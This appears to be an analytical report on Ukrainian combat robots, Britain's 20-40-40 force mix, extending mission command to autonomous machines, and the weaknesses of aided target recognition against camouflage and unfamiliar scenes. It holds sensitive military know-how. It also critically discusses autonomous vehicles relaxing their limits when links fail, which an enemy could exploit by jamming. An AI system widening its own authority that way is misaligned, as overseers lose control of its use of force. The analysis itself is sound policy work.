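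During the 45 days, operators sent the robot each morning to a village crossroads that Russian troops regularly tried to pass, and brought it back under cover each evening, as The Insider and Defence Leaders both describe. They controlled it from up to 10 kilometres away while aerial drones watched the area, according to *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026). The commander says that the robot answered every call for fire and that no Russians got through. If so, the robot controlled the crossroads by day, and at night either something else protected the crossroads, perhaps the drones, mines or soldiers nearby, or the Russians did not try to pass.

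Another reason for caution is that the robot that lasted 45 days may be a rare survivor, known only because it lasted. If the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of destroying a robot on each day of duty, the chance that it lasts 45 days is 0.95^45, or about 10 per cent. A unit that tried this with ten robots could expect one to survive. At a 2 per cent daily risk, about four would survive. These rates are invented, but some real loss rates are much worse. Near Pokrovsk, where the roads were full of drones, a supply robot lasted two trips on average. To judge the 45-day result, we would need to know how many other robots Ukrainian units posted at crossroads and how long each one lasted.

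Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, and compares them to tanks without infantry. A tank can control a street with its fire while enemy soldiers sit in the cellars on both sides. Somebody still has to search those cellars, dig new positions, free a jammed gun and deal with the civilians who come out. Robots on wheels or tracks can't follow soldiers over rubble or up a staircase. Aerial drones guided the two prisoners to Ukrainian lines in 2025, but couldn't search them or treat a wound.

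Robots also depend on their communication links, and many can lose them at once. After unregistered Starlink satellite terminals were blocked in Ukraine in February 2026, most Russian units had to go back to radio control. Their robots regularly lost the signal in low ground, and some operators had to stay beside machines they were supposed to control from a distance. Soldiers in a line of infantry positions are in serious trouble if they lose their radios, but they can still shoot, while remotely controlled guns that lose their links can't unless they are designed to fire without an operator, which Zinkevych opposes.

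Machines have advantages in defence, particularly as sentries. A Ukrainian reconnaissance robot can wait in one place for four days. Near Kostiantynivka, a ground robot detected a Russian column advancing under cover of fog, and operators sent attack drones against the column. In another case, an armed robot found two enemy drones lying in ambush and helped soldiers repel an assault, though this account again comes from the manufacturer (Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*). Robots seem much more useful working alongside soldiers than replacing them.

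### What the 22,000 missions were

Zelensky's claim of more than 22,000 missions in three months roughly matches his government's figures, though these differ. *Number of ground drone missions on battlefield rose to 9,000 in March* (Levytska, 2026) reports a defence ministry total of about 21,500 for the first quarter of 2026. *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (Ukrinform, 2026) gives about 24,500 for the same quarter, with over 7,500 missions in January and over 9,000 in March. The higher total fits these monthly figures better, because it leaves about 8,000 missions for February, while the lower one leaves no more than about 5,000, an odd fall between two busier months.

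The ministry counts missions that units log in its combat software, and units earn points towards new robots for missions they can document. This gives them a reason to record every mission, and perhaps to make two short trips when one would do. Some of the growth also comes from more units using ground robots, up from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March*). Missions per unit rose only from about 43 to 54 a month. Outsiders can't audit any of these figures.

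Most of the missions were not assaults. A Ukrainian officer responsible for developing ground systems put supply and evacuation at 47 per cent, engineering work such as laying and clearing mines at about 25 per cent, and combat and special tasks at the remaining 28 per cent or so. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which is famous for robot attacks, Bidochko found that about 95 per cent of tasks were supply or evacuation and only 2 per cent were combat. Applied to 22,000 missions, the officer's figures would mean about 6,200 combat and special tasks, while the brigade's would mean about 440 combat tasks.

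| If all units matched | Supply and evacuation | Engineering | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's estimate | 10,340 | 5,500 | Up to 6,160, including special tasks |
| The 3rd Assault Brigade | About 20,900 | Not given separately | 440 |

The brigade may simply run an unusually large supply operation. Its robots' monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. The number of missions has also kept growing, to more than 25,000 in August 2026 (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*). But even at the higher estimate for combat, nearly three in four missions did not involve fighting. The robots probably contribute most to holding ground by bringing water, food and ammunition to the soldiers who hold it.

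### Replacing a third of the infantry

Ukraine's shortage of infantry gives its officers a strong reason to use robots, even if robots make poor infantry. Zinkevych told Kottasová and colleagues that Ukraine would never outnumber Russia in personnel and must find its advantage in technology. He said the goal for 2026 was to replace a third of infantry with drones and robots. Desertion and failures in mobilisation have made the shortage worse, and soldiers near Pokrovsk often spent weeks or months at their positions because drones made relieving them so dangerous.

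A robot with a machine gun may be worse than four trained soldiers at a crossroads, but a Ukrainian commander may be choosing between the robot and nobody. In that case, even a robot that can't search cellars is useful if it is better than an empty position, and the 45-day story suggests that it can be.

Robots are also cheaper to lose than soldiers. DevDroid's machine costs $26,000 to $29,000, while Ukraine pays about $340,000 in compensation for each soldier killed, enough to buy about 12 robots. At the invented loss rate of 5 per cent a day, 12 robots would cover one position by day for about eight months. This comparison leaves out the cost of operators and mechanics, and saving money is not the main reason to avoid a soldier's death.

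It's harder to judge whether Ukraine is meeting its goal, because officials describe it in different ways. The Insider reports a plan to replace up to 30 per cent of personnel on the hardest parts of the front by the end of 2026, which is far fewer people than a third of all infantry. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* mentions a possible 80 per cent later.

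"Replace" is also ambiguous. Suppose 30 soldiers hold a village and ten of them spend their time carrying supplies and wounded comrades. If robots take over the carrying, the army has replaced a third of its soldiers there, but the village is still held entirely by soldiers. Ukraine is more likely to reach its target this way, given what its robots mostly do. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, similarly concludes that the machines are becoming indispensable but can't replace infantry.

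An army with enough soldiers has less reason to use robots where they are a poor substitute. For the U.S. Army, the Ukrainian record supports using robots to carry loads, watch and attack first, but gives much weaker support for using them to hold a captured village.

### Britain's 20-40-40 mix

Britain approaches the same choice through equipment in its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. The review proposes that crewed vehicles and aircraft make up 20 per cent of the army's mix and control the reusable uncrewed systems that make up another 40 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent would be consumables, meaning shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones. The Droid at the crossroads would count as reusable, and the explosive robots in the Kharkiv attack as consumable.

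The percentages mean little unless it is clear what they count. An invented force with 10 tanks at £8 million each, 20 reusable drones at £100,000 each and 20 one-way drones at £1,000 each is exactly 20-40-40 by number, but the tanks account for more than 97 per cent of the cost. If 2,000 artillery shells were also counted, almost all the items would be consumable. The formula makes most sense as a rough share of fighting power, which is much harder to measure than numbers or cost.

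The British mix and the Ukrainian assaults also differ in where they place people. In the British mix, crews stay in the force mainly to control other machines. The Ukrainian assaults needed controllers too, but they also needed infantry five kilometres back, ready to walk in and take over. The British formula counts platforms and leaves out riflemen, so a brigade could match it perfectly and still have too few soldiers to occupy a village.

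## Mission command when the subordinate is a machine

Under the British plan, a crew has to control several uncrewed vehicles as well as its own. It can't steer them all by hand, so it will have to tell each one what to achieve and leave at least part of the method to the machine. Armies already command people this way, which they call mission command, and some military writers want to extend it to robots.

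### What mission command asks of a subordinate

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines mission command as an approach that lets subordinates make decisions and carry them out as the situation requires. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena, Prussian reformers realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German army wrote their method, *Auftragstaktik*, into its 1888 drill regulations after decades of debate and three wars. The 2019 manual still appears to be current, since the U.S. Army's survey of its doctrine changes in March 2026 mentions no replacement.

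The commander states the purpose and end state in a paragraph short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. In 1864, for example, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and damage the country behind it, and left him "free to execute it" in his own way.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sets out which of the manual's seven principles fit machines, following a 2020 assessment by Bunker.

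| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Does it fit a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Do the job to standard, so that the commander can judge how much to delegate | Yes |
| Mutual trust | Earn the commander's confidence, and rely on his support | No |
| Shared understanding | See the situation and the problem much as the commander does | Partly |
| Commander's intent | Know the purpose and end state well enough to act without further orders | Partly |
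| Mission orders | Work out the method for achieving a given result | Partly |
| Disciplined initiative | Follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act within the intent | Partly |
| Risk acceptance | Act when the outcome is uncertain, without gambling | Yes |

The "yes" for risk is a generous rating. Software can calculate the chance of losing a vehicle, but accepting a risk also means judging whether the objective is worth the possible loss.

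ADP 6-0 makes initiative a duty. A subordinate who can't reach his commander must depart from orders that no longer make sense. If he is unsure whether to ask first or seize a passing opportunity, he should act, provided he stays within the commander's intent. He must also consider whether acting alone will disrupt coordination with the rest of the operation. He answers to his commander for how he used his authority, but the commander remains responsible for everything that happened.

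In Sicily in July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. They could no longer follow the plan, but small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure.

Soldiers do not always get this much freedom. While the Army was revising the manual, General Stephen Townsend admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Comparing robots only with the manual's ideal subordinate would therefore be unfair.

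### From the joystick to the objective

In 2017 the U.S. Army published an article about work at CERDEC, its communications research centre, that ranked machines by how much instruction they need:

- Command by directive: a person controls each machine at every step, as with a bomb-disposal robot on a joystick. This requires a fast and reliable radio link.
- Command by plan: a person sets the task and marks points on a map, and the software works out how to reach them, for instance by going round obstacles.
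- Command by intent: a person gives only the objective, such as patrolling and securing an area, and the software works out the rest.

CERDEC's route-planning software for reconnaissance vehicles was an early step towards command by plan, but command by intent was still a goal. A later Army programme aimed to free soldiers from constantly steering robots, so that the robots would become helpers "instead of a ball and chain" (Defence Blog's *U.S. Army seeks to find mission command concepts*).

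The ladder usefully separates the amount of detail in an order from the question of who approves an action. A robot under command by intent may still have to ask before it fires. However, an objective does not amount to a commander's intent in the doctrinal sense. "Patrol and secure this area" is a task without a purpose, and a subordinate needs the purpose when the task stops making sense. For example, a patrol securing a crossroads should wave a line of buses through if the purpose is to let civilians leave, but should at least stop and search them if the purpose is to keep enemy reinforcements out. A machine given only the objective would treat the buses the same way in both cases.

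### Putting the purpose into an order

Mission command can work with machines only if four conditions are met. The commander must be able to express his intent in a form the machine can act on. The machine must detect when its orders no longer fit the situation. The commander must be able to predict the machine's behaviour well enough to rely on it, and a person must remain responsible for the result.

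A commander can keep his intent short because soldiers fill in the gaps. A captain who tells a sergeant to keep a road open doesn't need to add that the sergeant shouldn't demolish the houses beside it, because they share years of training, a professional language and common sense. A machine has only what somebody has put into it, so the commander may have to write down every exception. His order then becomes the long list of instructions that mission command is supposed to avoid.

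He doesn't have to write most of that list every time, though. ADP 6-0 already tells commanders to leave standing procedures out of their orders because units know them. A robot could likewise carry a tested set of permanent limits and receive a short order for each night. Hepworth and colleagues want designers and soldiers to build those limits together, so that the limits reflect the law, ethics and doctrine that bind the commander. They also point to JSwarm, a language for directing groups of robots, based on the Aboriginal Australian language Jingulu.

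A robot can also repeat its order before it leaves, as soldiers do in a "back brief". This would catch a wrong map reference but probably not a missing exception, because a commander who forgot to mention the houses will not notice that the robot leaves them out too. The method should work best for a narrow task such as watching a road, where soldiers can add exceptions as they discover them, and is much less convincing for an assault on a town.

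### Noticing that the orders no longer fit

Initiative begins when a subordinate realises something has changed. ADP 6-0 gives three examples: the enemy does something unforeseen, a more serious threat appears, or an unexpected opportunity arises. Designers can prepare a machine for changes they have thought of, such as a blocked road or a flat battery, but they can't write a specific test for an event nobody foresaw.

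But it may be enough for the machine to detect that its sensor readings differ from what the order described, then stop and ask for instructions, without understanding the event. People also miss changes, especially after two nights without sleep.

A robot designed to stop when events make its orders unsuitable would often stop needlessly. As an invented example, suppose it records 1,000 events in a month, ten of which make its orders unsuitable. Its software catches nine of the ten, but also stops for 5 per cent of the ordinary events. That makes about 59 stops, of which 50 are needless. While the radio works, an operator can deal with each stop in a minute. If the link is down, the robot stands idle each time. Its designers can make it stop less often, but it will then probably miss more of the events that matter.

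Under mission command, a sergeant in doubt should act, but a machine with low confidence should usually stop, at least where force is involved, because it may be operating outside the conditions in which people tested it.

### Predicting what the machine will do

Trust under ADP 6-0 comes from shared experience, competence and character, and it must be mutual. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't return a commander's trust, so they speak of his confidence in the machine instead. They also concede that it may be impossible to predict everything an AI-enabled system does, which is serious because a commander has to plan the rest of his operation around what his subordinates are likely to do.

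Commanders can't fully predict how a machine or a sergeant will act, but they delegate more to sergeants with a good record. Army Cyber Command treats its AI agents in much the same way. People check the agents' work every day and give them more autonomy as they prove reliable, though for now a human stays in the loop for all of it (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)).

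Daily checking suits work that produces many results a day. It is harder to apply to a picket, a small outpost that watches an approach, because months may pass before an enemy comes. Even 100 trial nights without a serious mistake would be consistent with a true rate of 3 per cent a night, since a system with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run (0.97^100). At that rate, 12 pickets would make about 11 serious mistakes in a month. Several pickets might also fail on the same night, because identical software can fail in the same way at the same time, which rarely happens with 12 sergeants.

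Better evidence may come from the Army's III Corps, which will test an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company (MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026)). The trials may have to be quick, because the Army wants to field autonomous reconnaissance systems no later than fiscal 2028, which leaves less than two years (Army Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026)).

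Soldiers may also trust a robot for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software favours the radio beacon it has followed most often. The platoon concludes that the vehicle is fond of him and starts treating it like a dog. This is harmless with a supply vehicle, but soldiers who see loyalty in a machine may stop checking what it does.

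### Who answers for the result

A commander who delegates authority formally remains responsible for the result, whether his subordinate is a soldier or a machine. A sergeant can object to a bad order, must also answer for how he carried it out, and has reason to be careful because his own life is at risk. A robot provides only a log, so the commander may have to answer alone for a software fault that he had no means of finding.

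Hepworth and colleagues reply that people make decisions at every stage from design to deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. They would hold the whole unit to account through established military rules and doctrine. Their reply answers the complaint that nobody decided anything, but the designer, tester, purchasing official and captain in such a chain can each blame the next. A partial remedy is for every order to name the officer who answers for the machine and can recall it. Naming an officer does not settle who is legally responsible for an attack.

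### The meaningful human command proposal

Hepworth and colleagues, from two Australian universities and RAND Australia, want to replace "meaningful human control", a phrase long used in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". By control they mean a person supervising the system, understanding what it is doing and being able to step in. They argue that this wastes much of the benefit of autonomy, because it slows the machine to human speed and often depends on a link that the enemy can jam. Under meaningful human command, the commander sets the purpose and limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them.

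They took the term from Devitt, who introduced it in 2023 for a slightly different idea. She proposed detailed directives written in advance, like the instructions patients leave for their doctors.

One fictional example is a casualty evacuation. A wounded soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep aircraft away, so his commander loads him onto an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast route over open ground, a partly hidden one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

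On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the machine equivalent of disciplined initiative.

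A good soldier would probably have done the same, but the example is easy. On a 40-minute journey, the vehicle exceeded its limit by 48 seconds to save a life. It was unarmed and met no civilians. The case would be harder if the casualty were getting worse and the detour led through a village.

The most worrying part is that the vehicle relaxes a limit because its link has failed, so an enemy could widen the vehicle's authority by jamming the link. As with the jammed reconnaissance drone described earlier, this may be acceptable for movement but not for weapons.

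Nobody has tested the proposal on a real vehicle, and Hepworth and colleagues say that the one they describe is fictional. In their story, somebody trained, evaluated and certified it months earlier, which is the hardest part of the problem. They leave open how to verify that a machine follows the same norms as a soldier. An army could begin a trial with dummies instead of casualties. It could send vehicles on 200 journeys, cut the link at random, and ask experienced sergeants to judge the detours without knowing whether software or a person had chosen them.

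### Stronger subordinates or closer supervision

AI may also change how much freedom commanders give their human subordinates. Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), expects AI to strengthen mission command if the Army uses it well. Leaders at every level would share a better picture of the battle and spend less effort sorting data. But he warns that relying too heavily on a program's recommendations could weaken leaders' initiative.

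War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) argues that the benefit depends on education. It describes an imaginary infantry company in 2028 where algorithms suggest where to fight and platoon leaders refine the suggestions. To do that well, the leaders must know how the system combines data to reach a recommendation. Major General Denise McPhail, who heads the Army's network technology command, similarly said in May 2026 that critical thinking remains a human job and that soldiers can't rely too heavily on AI (EIN Presswire, *LANPAC 2026*, 2026).

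Benjamin Jensen was more doubtful in 2019. According to C4ISRNET, he observed that algorithms were steadily moving choice away from individuals and asked, without answering, whether this was "fundamentally irreconcilable" with mission command.

The fear of centralised control follows easily from his point. If headquarters can see through every drone, and its software recommends a move for every squad, a colonel will be tempted to give the orders himself. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, warned in the nineteenth century that a commander who keeps intervening does other people's work and takes on more than he can do. Leaders can fall into this habit without AI. Colonel Bell of the 101st Airborne Division recalled watching a squad leader radio a team leader who was about ten metres away.

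Robots may make commanders more tempted to bypass subordinate leaders, because a robot will take instructions from anyone with the right access. When a colonel bypasses a captain to move a squad, the captain or the squad leader may object.

AI could strengthen or weaken a brigade's mission command, depending on the commander. So far, both the hopes and the fears rest mostly on argument. An exercise could measure the effect by comparing, with and without the software, how many decisions company commanders make without asking and how often headquarters overrules them.

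### Eight hours without a link

A headquarters can direct machines closely only while it can communicate with them. Army guidance from October 2026 describes the service's communications as "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links", according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026). Robert Brown, who led a Pentagon task force on operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, warned at Jensen's 2019 event that units relying only on data would "fail miserably in degraded mode".

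Bell's companies deliberately kept radio silence except when they attacked. In Wright's transcript, he calls the method "silent, violent, silent". Companies called in at set times and might otherwise be out of touch for four to eight hours.

A picket can't just copy the companies, because they were getting into position to attack and a picket's job is to give warning. Tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour would cover 120 kilometres during four hours of silence. A picket should therefore stay quiet only until something happens. Machines have an advantage here, because a transmission that reveals their position doesn't put a soldier's life at risk.

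Suppose a company and an uncrewed picket are each watching a bridge at 3.40 in the morning, out of contact, with orders to expect tanks from the north. About 200 people on foot, a few cars and a line of tractors pulling trailers arrive at each bridge instead.

The company commander sees that his orders don't cover this. He holds fire and sends a few soldiers to lead the refugees off the bridge, while the others watch for tanks behind them. He breaks radio silence if he thinks the brigade needs to know. He may get it wrong, because tired soldiers who expect tanks may shoot at the first engine they hear. But because he knows why he is at the bridge, he knows what to do even though nobody mentioned refugees in advance.

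The picket's sensors pick up engines and heat on the road, from the direction and at the time given in the order. If its software labels the tractors as armour, it may send a false report as soon as the link returns. Artillery could then fire on the refugees even if the picket is unarmed.

Designers could make the picket hold back whenever it detects people on foot. This would protect the refugees, but an enemy who learned the rule could drive tanks behind a crowd of civilians. The machine's safest course is to keep watching, use no force and send its pictures to a person.

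### An order for the picket

The example order below is for a picket of one small drone and two ground robots, one of them armed with a machine gun. They watch a bridge 25 kilometres north of the brigade. All the details are invented.

| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn the brigade of armour coming from the north early enough for its reserve to block the road. Holding the bridge is not part of the task. |
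| Person responsible | The reconnaissance company commander, or the duty lieutenant while he sleeps |
| Area | Within 2 kilometres of the bridge, and never inside the village |
| Time limit | 20.00 to 06.00. The order then ends and the robots drive home by a set route. |
| Permitted without asking | Move between three positions that soldiers have checked; point cameras; fly the drone; break radio silence to report |
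| Only with a person's approval | Unlock the gun; pass a location to the artillery; leave the area early, except as stated under lost link |
| Conditions for stopping | People on foot, friendly troops, vehicles of no expected type, or a position error of more than 100 metres. Stay still, keep watching and send pictures. |
| Action on losing the link | Keep watching with the same permissions and no new ones. Try the second radio. If anything approaches the bridge, send the drone home with the pictures. |

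The drone carries the warning as a runner would, so its speed affects how far out the picket has to be. Tanks at 30 kilometres an hour need 50 minutes to reach the brigade from the bridge. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour brings the warning in 25 minutes, leaving the brigade 25. If the reserve needs 20 minutes to get into position, the brigade commander has five minutes to decide. A picket with a working radio could give the reserve its 20 minutes from 10 kilometres out, but one that relies on the drone must be at least 20 kilometres out.

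A good officer's order to a sergeant would give him more freedom if he lost contact and oblige him to use his initiative if he saw something strange on the road. The robotic picket gains no authority when it loses contact, and when it sees something strange it has to stay still and send pictures. The picket's order lets the robots choose how to move and watch, which resembles mission command, but everything that involves force stays closer to command by directive. The line about purpose is mainly for the lieutenant, who needs it to interpret odd pictures at night.

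The refugees' arrival meets the first condition for stopping, so the robots stay still and send pictures to the lieutenant by radio, or by drone if the link is down. He sees families on trailers instead of the label "tracked vehicles". This works only if the software can detect people on foot in the dark and the lieutenant is awake to look. Soldiers at the bridge could also have asked the refugees whether they had seen any tanks.

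## Identifying targets by machine

The order for the robotic picket works only if software can tell refugees from infantry and tractors from tanks, in the dark and without help. Armies call such software aided target recognition, or AiTR. It marks and labels possible targets in images from a camera, thermal sight or radar, and leaves a person to judge them. The name overstates what the software does, because a correct label on a vehicle doesn't show whose it is or whether anyone may attack it.

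### From a shape to a lawful target

If a drone's camera detects something under the trees beside a road, soldiers have to answer four questions before they fire at it. The picture helps less with each successive question.

| Step | Question | How far an image goes | What else it may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is anything there? | Usually far enough, unless the object is tiny or well hidden | A second sensor |
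| Recognition | What class of thing is it? | Often far enough: a tracked vehicle, a truck, a person | A closer look from another angle |
| Identification | Which type is it, and whose? | Sometimes settles the type, seldom the owner | Positions of friendly units, radio signals, where it came from |
| Judging lawfulness | May soldiers attack it now? | Rarely far enough | What the people are doing, their status, who else is nearby |

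An attack needs all four steps, but a screen can do useful work with only the first two. A report of "eight tracked vehicles heading west, owner unknown" lets the brigade start preparing while somebody finds out more.

Engineers usually divide the work differently. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software for radar images, describes only two stages: detection, which finds where something is, and classification, which assigns it to a category. Even a perfect program of this kind would only partly identify a target. It might correctly classify a tank in eastern Ukraine as a T-72, but both armies there drive T-72s, so the operator still wouldn't know whether to shoot.

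People are harder to judge than tanks. The label "person" fits an infantryman, a farmer carrying a spade, a medic and a soldier too badly wounded to fight. They differ mostly in conduct and status, which an observer may need several minutes to work out. Software that labelled people would have drawn the same boxes around the two Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region before and after they held up a cardboard sign in 2025. Developers could train a program to spot raised hands and white cloth, but frightened people also surrender in ways that the training images don't show.

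### How software produces a labelled box

People first collect images of the vehicles they want to find, draw a box round each vehicle and enter its name. A neural network then predicts the boxes and names, and a training program compares its predictions with the human answers and adjusts the network to reduce the errors. After many rounds, the developers test the network on images they did not use for training.

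In the field, the network processes the video and produces boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. Someone sets a threshold, and the display leaves out every box that scores below it. With a lower threshold, the display shows more hidden vehicles but also more rocks and farm sheds mislabeled as vehicles.

A score such as "Tank, 0.92" means a 92 per cent chance that the object is a tank only if about 92 in every 100 boxes with that score are correct. Developers can check this only on the images they have. A program with a fixed list of vehicle types may also label an unfamiliar vehicle as the most similar type on the list and give it a high score.

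Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes how the Army wants aided target recognition to work on a squad's drone. Currently, a soldier searches the video by eye, often for a long time. In a 2025 experiment at Fort Irwin, the drone took off, flew to an area, searched it and sent back its detections without further human input. The detections appeared on the digital map that soldiers already carry. One squad leader liked being able to choose which detections to put forward for attack. This division of work is reasonable if the squad leader has some way to tell which detections are wrong.

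Good training images are scarce because armies keep theirs secret and enemies don't share their own. BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, uses a battlefield simulator to make synthetic images to train its software for American armoured vehicles. In Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), a company executive explains that the older training data came from aircraft, so the models had to be retrained to recognise vehicles from the ground. He also claims that soldiers with target recognition always beat soldiers without it, but he gives no figures.

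### When the field differs from the training images

A program may identify targets very well in held-back test images but badly in the field. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, meaning that the data the sensor collects in use follow a different pattern from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds, which are easy to illustrate with military examples. Snow or dusk changes how everything looks. The enemy may bring a vehicle that the program wasn't trained to recognise. The most awkward case for an army is "concept shift", in which the picture stays the same but the right label changes. For example, the enemy may capture a friendly truck and drive it towards friendly troops.

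One European test indicates how large the loss can be. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military footage that only the project's partners hold, so no developer could have trained on it. The footage shows people and vehicles in Norwegian snow and French rain, some half hidden by trees. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent.

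Average precision measures how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false boxes, over the whole range of thresholds, so it is not the same as the share of vehicles found. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. Some detectors scored lower because their boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, an error that would matter little to soldiers. However, the detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, and tanks and family cars were in the same class, so the operator would still have had to judge the threat after a correct detection.

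The detectors did worst on small objects seen from the air, where none scored above 10 per cent on a stricter version of the measure. "Small" means less than 32 by 32 pixels in area, which is an ordinary size for a tank in a drone's image. The detectors worked on images 640 pixels wide. If such an image spans 160 metres of ground, a 7-metre hull is 28 pixels long, and it would be much smaller in an image from a drone searching a whole valley.

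Extra training on civilian drone images from Chinese cities helped with some views and hurt others. One detector's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent on footage from the air but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent on footage from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that armies still need military training images. Their test covers detectors trained without such images, so it is little guide to how well a system trained with them would perform.

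Radar works through cloud and darkness, but programs that read radar images can learn to recognise the background instead of the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on a well-known set of radar images of ten military vehicle types. It correctly identified the vehicle in 99 per cent of new images. When he blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network, it still got 73 per cent right from the ground around the edge, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Other researchers had found the same weakness in these images 20 years earlier.

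The network did much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. On a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, it identified 96.8 per cent correctly in the kinds of scene it had trained on, sandstone and bare soil, but only 22.8 per cent among factories, streets and woods. Removing the background raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. Picking one model out of 40 is harder than telling a tank from a truck, and these results come from one researcher's preprint. The warning about test scores still holds, because anyone who had seen only the 96.8 per cent would have expected a reliable system.

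Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. It averaged 57 per cent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. When Shaya gave the network images of most vehicle types from the angle being tested but left out a few types, accuracy on those few fell from 22.4 to 9.0 per cent, because the network mostly assigned them to types it had been given from that angle. An army is likely to have a similar gap in its training images, with many of its own vehicles and only a few of the enemy's newest.

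An enemy can use camouflage to make vehicles look different from the images a detector was trained on. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to prepare a detector for this using only 24 training images for each of 15 military vehicle types, all without camouflage. The researchers used image-editing AI to add branches, nets and multispectral coverings to the training images, then tested the detector on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Its score rose by 20.1 points for branches and 14.4 for nets. It rose by only 4.4 points for multispectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, even after they tuned the editing model on a few real examples.

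These are useful gains from a method that needs few resources. But the photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to see and the hard part was identifying its type. A drone a kilometre away has to find the vehicle first. The method also works best for camouflage that the developers can describe, and an enemy can change his nets faster than an army can retrain and test its software.

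*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to monitor the software after it enters service and raise an alarm when incoming images no longer resemble the training data. Such a monitor might detect the first snow and prompt the operator to trust the boxes less, but it would not detect the captured truck, because nothing in the picture has changed.

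### What the U.S. Army has tried

Army researchers fielded AiTR years ago in Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly against improvised bombs, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project*. The version for a squad's small drone is newer, and the Army had not yet fielded it in August 2025.

During its trials of a new command network, the 4th Infantry Division first used AI target recognition in an exercise in November 2025. A drone streamed video, software labelled a vehicle as a tank, and the label generated a request for artillery fire. *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), a company account published by ASDNews, describes the software classifying "enemy T-72 tanks". The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, gave a more modest account to Breaking Defense (2025) and other reporters, saying that soldiers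 had spent a week training the models to recognise "hulks", the old vehicles that the Army shoots at on its ranges.

The range test was a fair check of whether the network could pass target data from a drone to a gun. It was an easy test of identification, because people on a range have already established whose vehicles are there and made sure that nobody is inside. A model trained to classify wrecks as tanks might also keep generating fire requests for tanks that are already destroyed. The software had identified only one target at a time, and Ellis hoped that it would later distinguish between several.

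In 2026 the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, adapted AiTR for drone missions with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to improve it. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre is combining AiTR with software that lets several drones work as a team, ahead of a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The models train on images from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets, which is the right aim given the evidence on distribution shift. The published account does not name the unit or give any results.

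The 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade used recognition software called Strike-AI on its medium-range reconnaissance drones at Fort Polk in April 2026. The software's detections helped direct mortars and one-way attack drones. In Wright's transcript, Colonel Bell reports that his battalions sometimes fired a round less than a minute after identifying a target, but couldn't yet do so every time. That figure excludes the time taken to identify the target and doesn't show whether the identification was correct.

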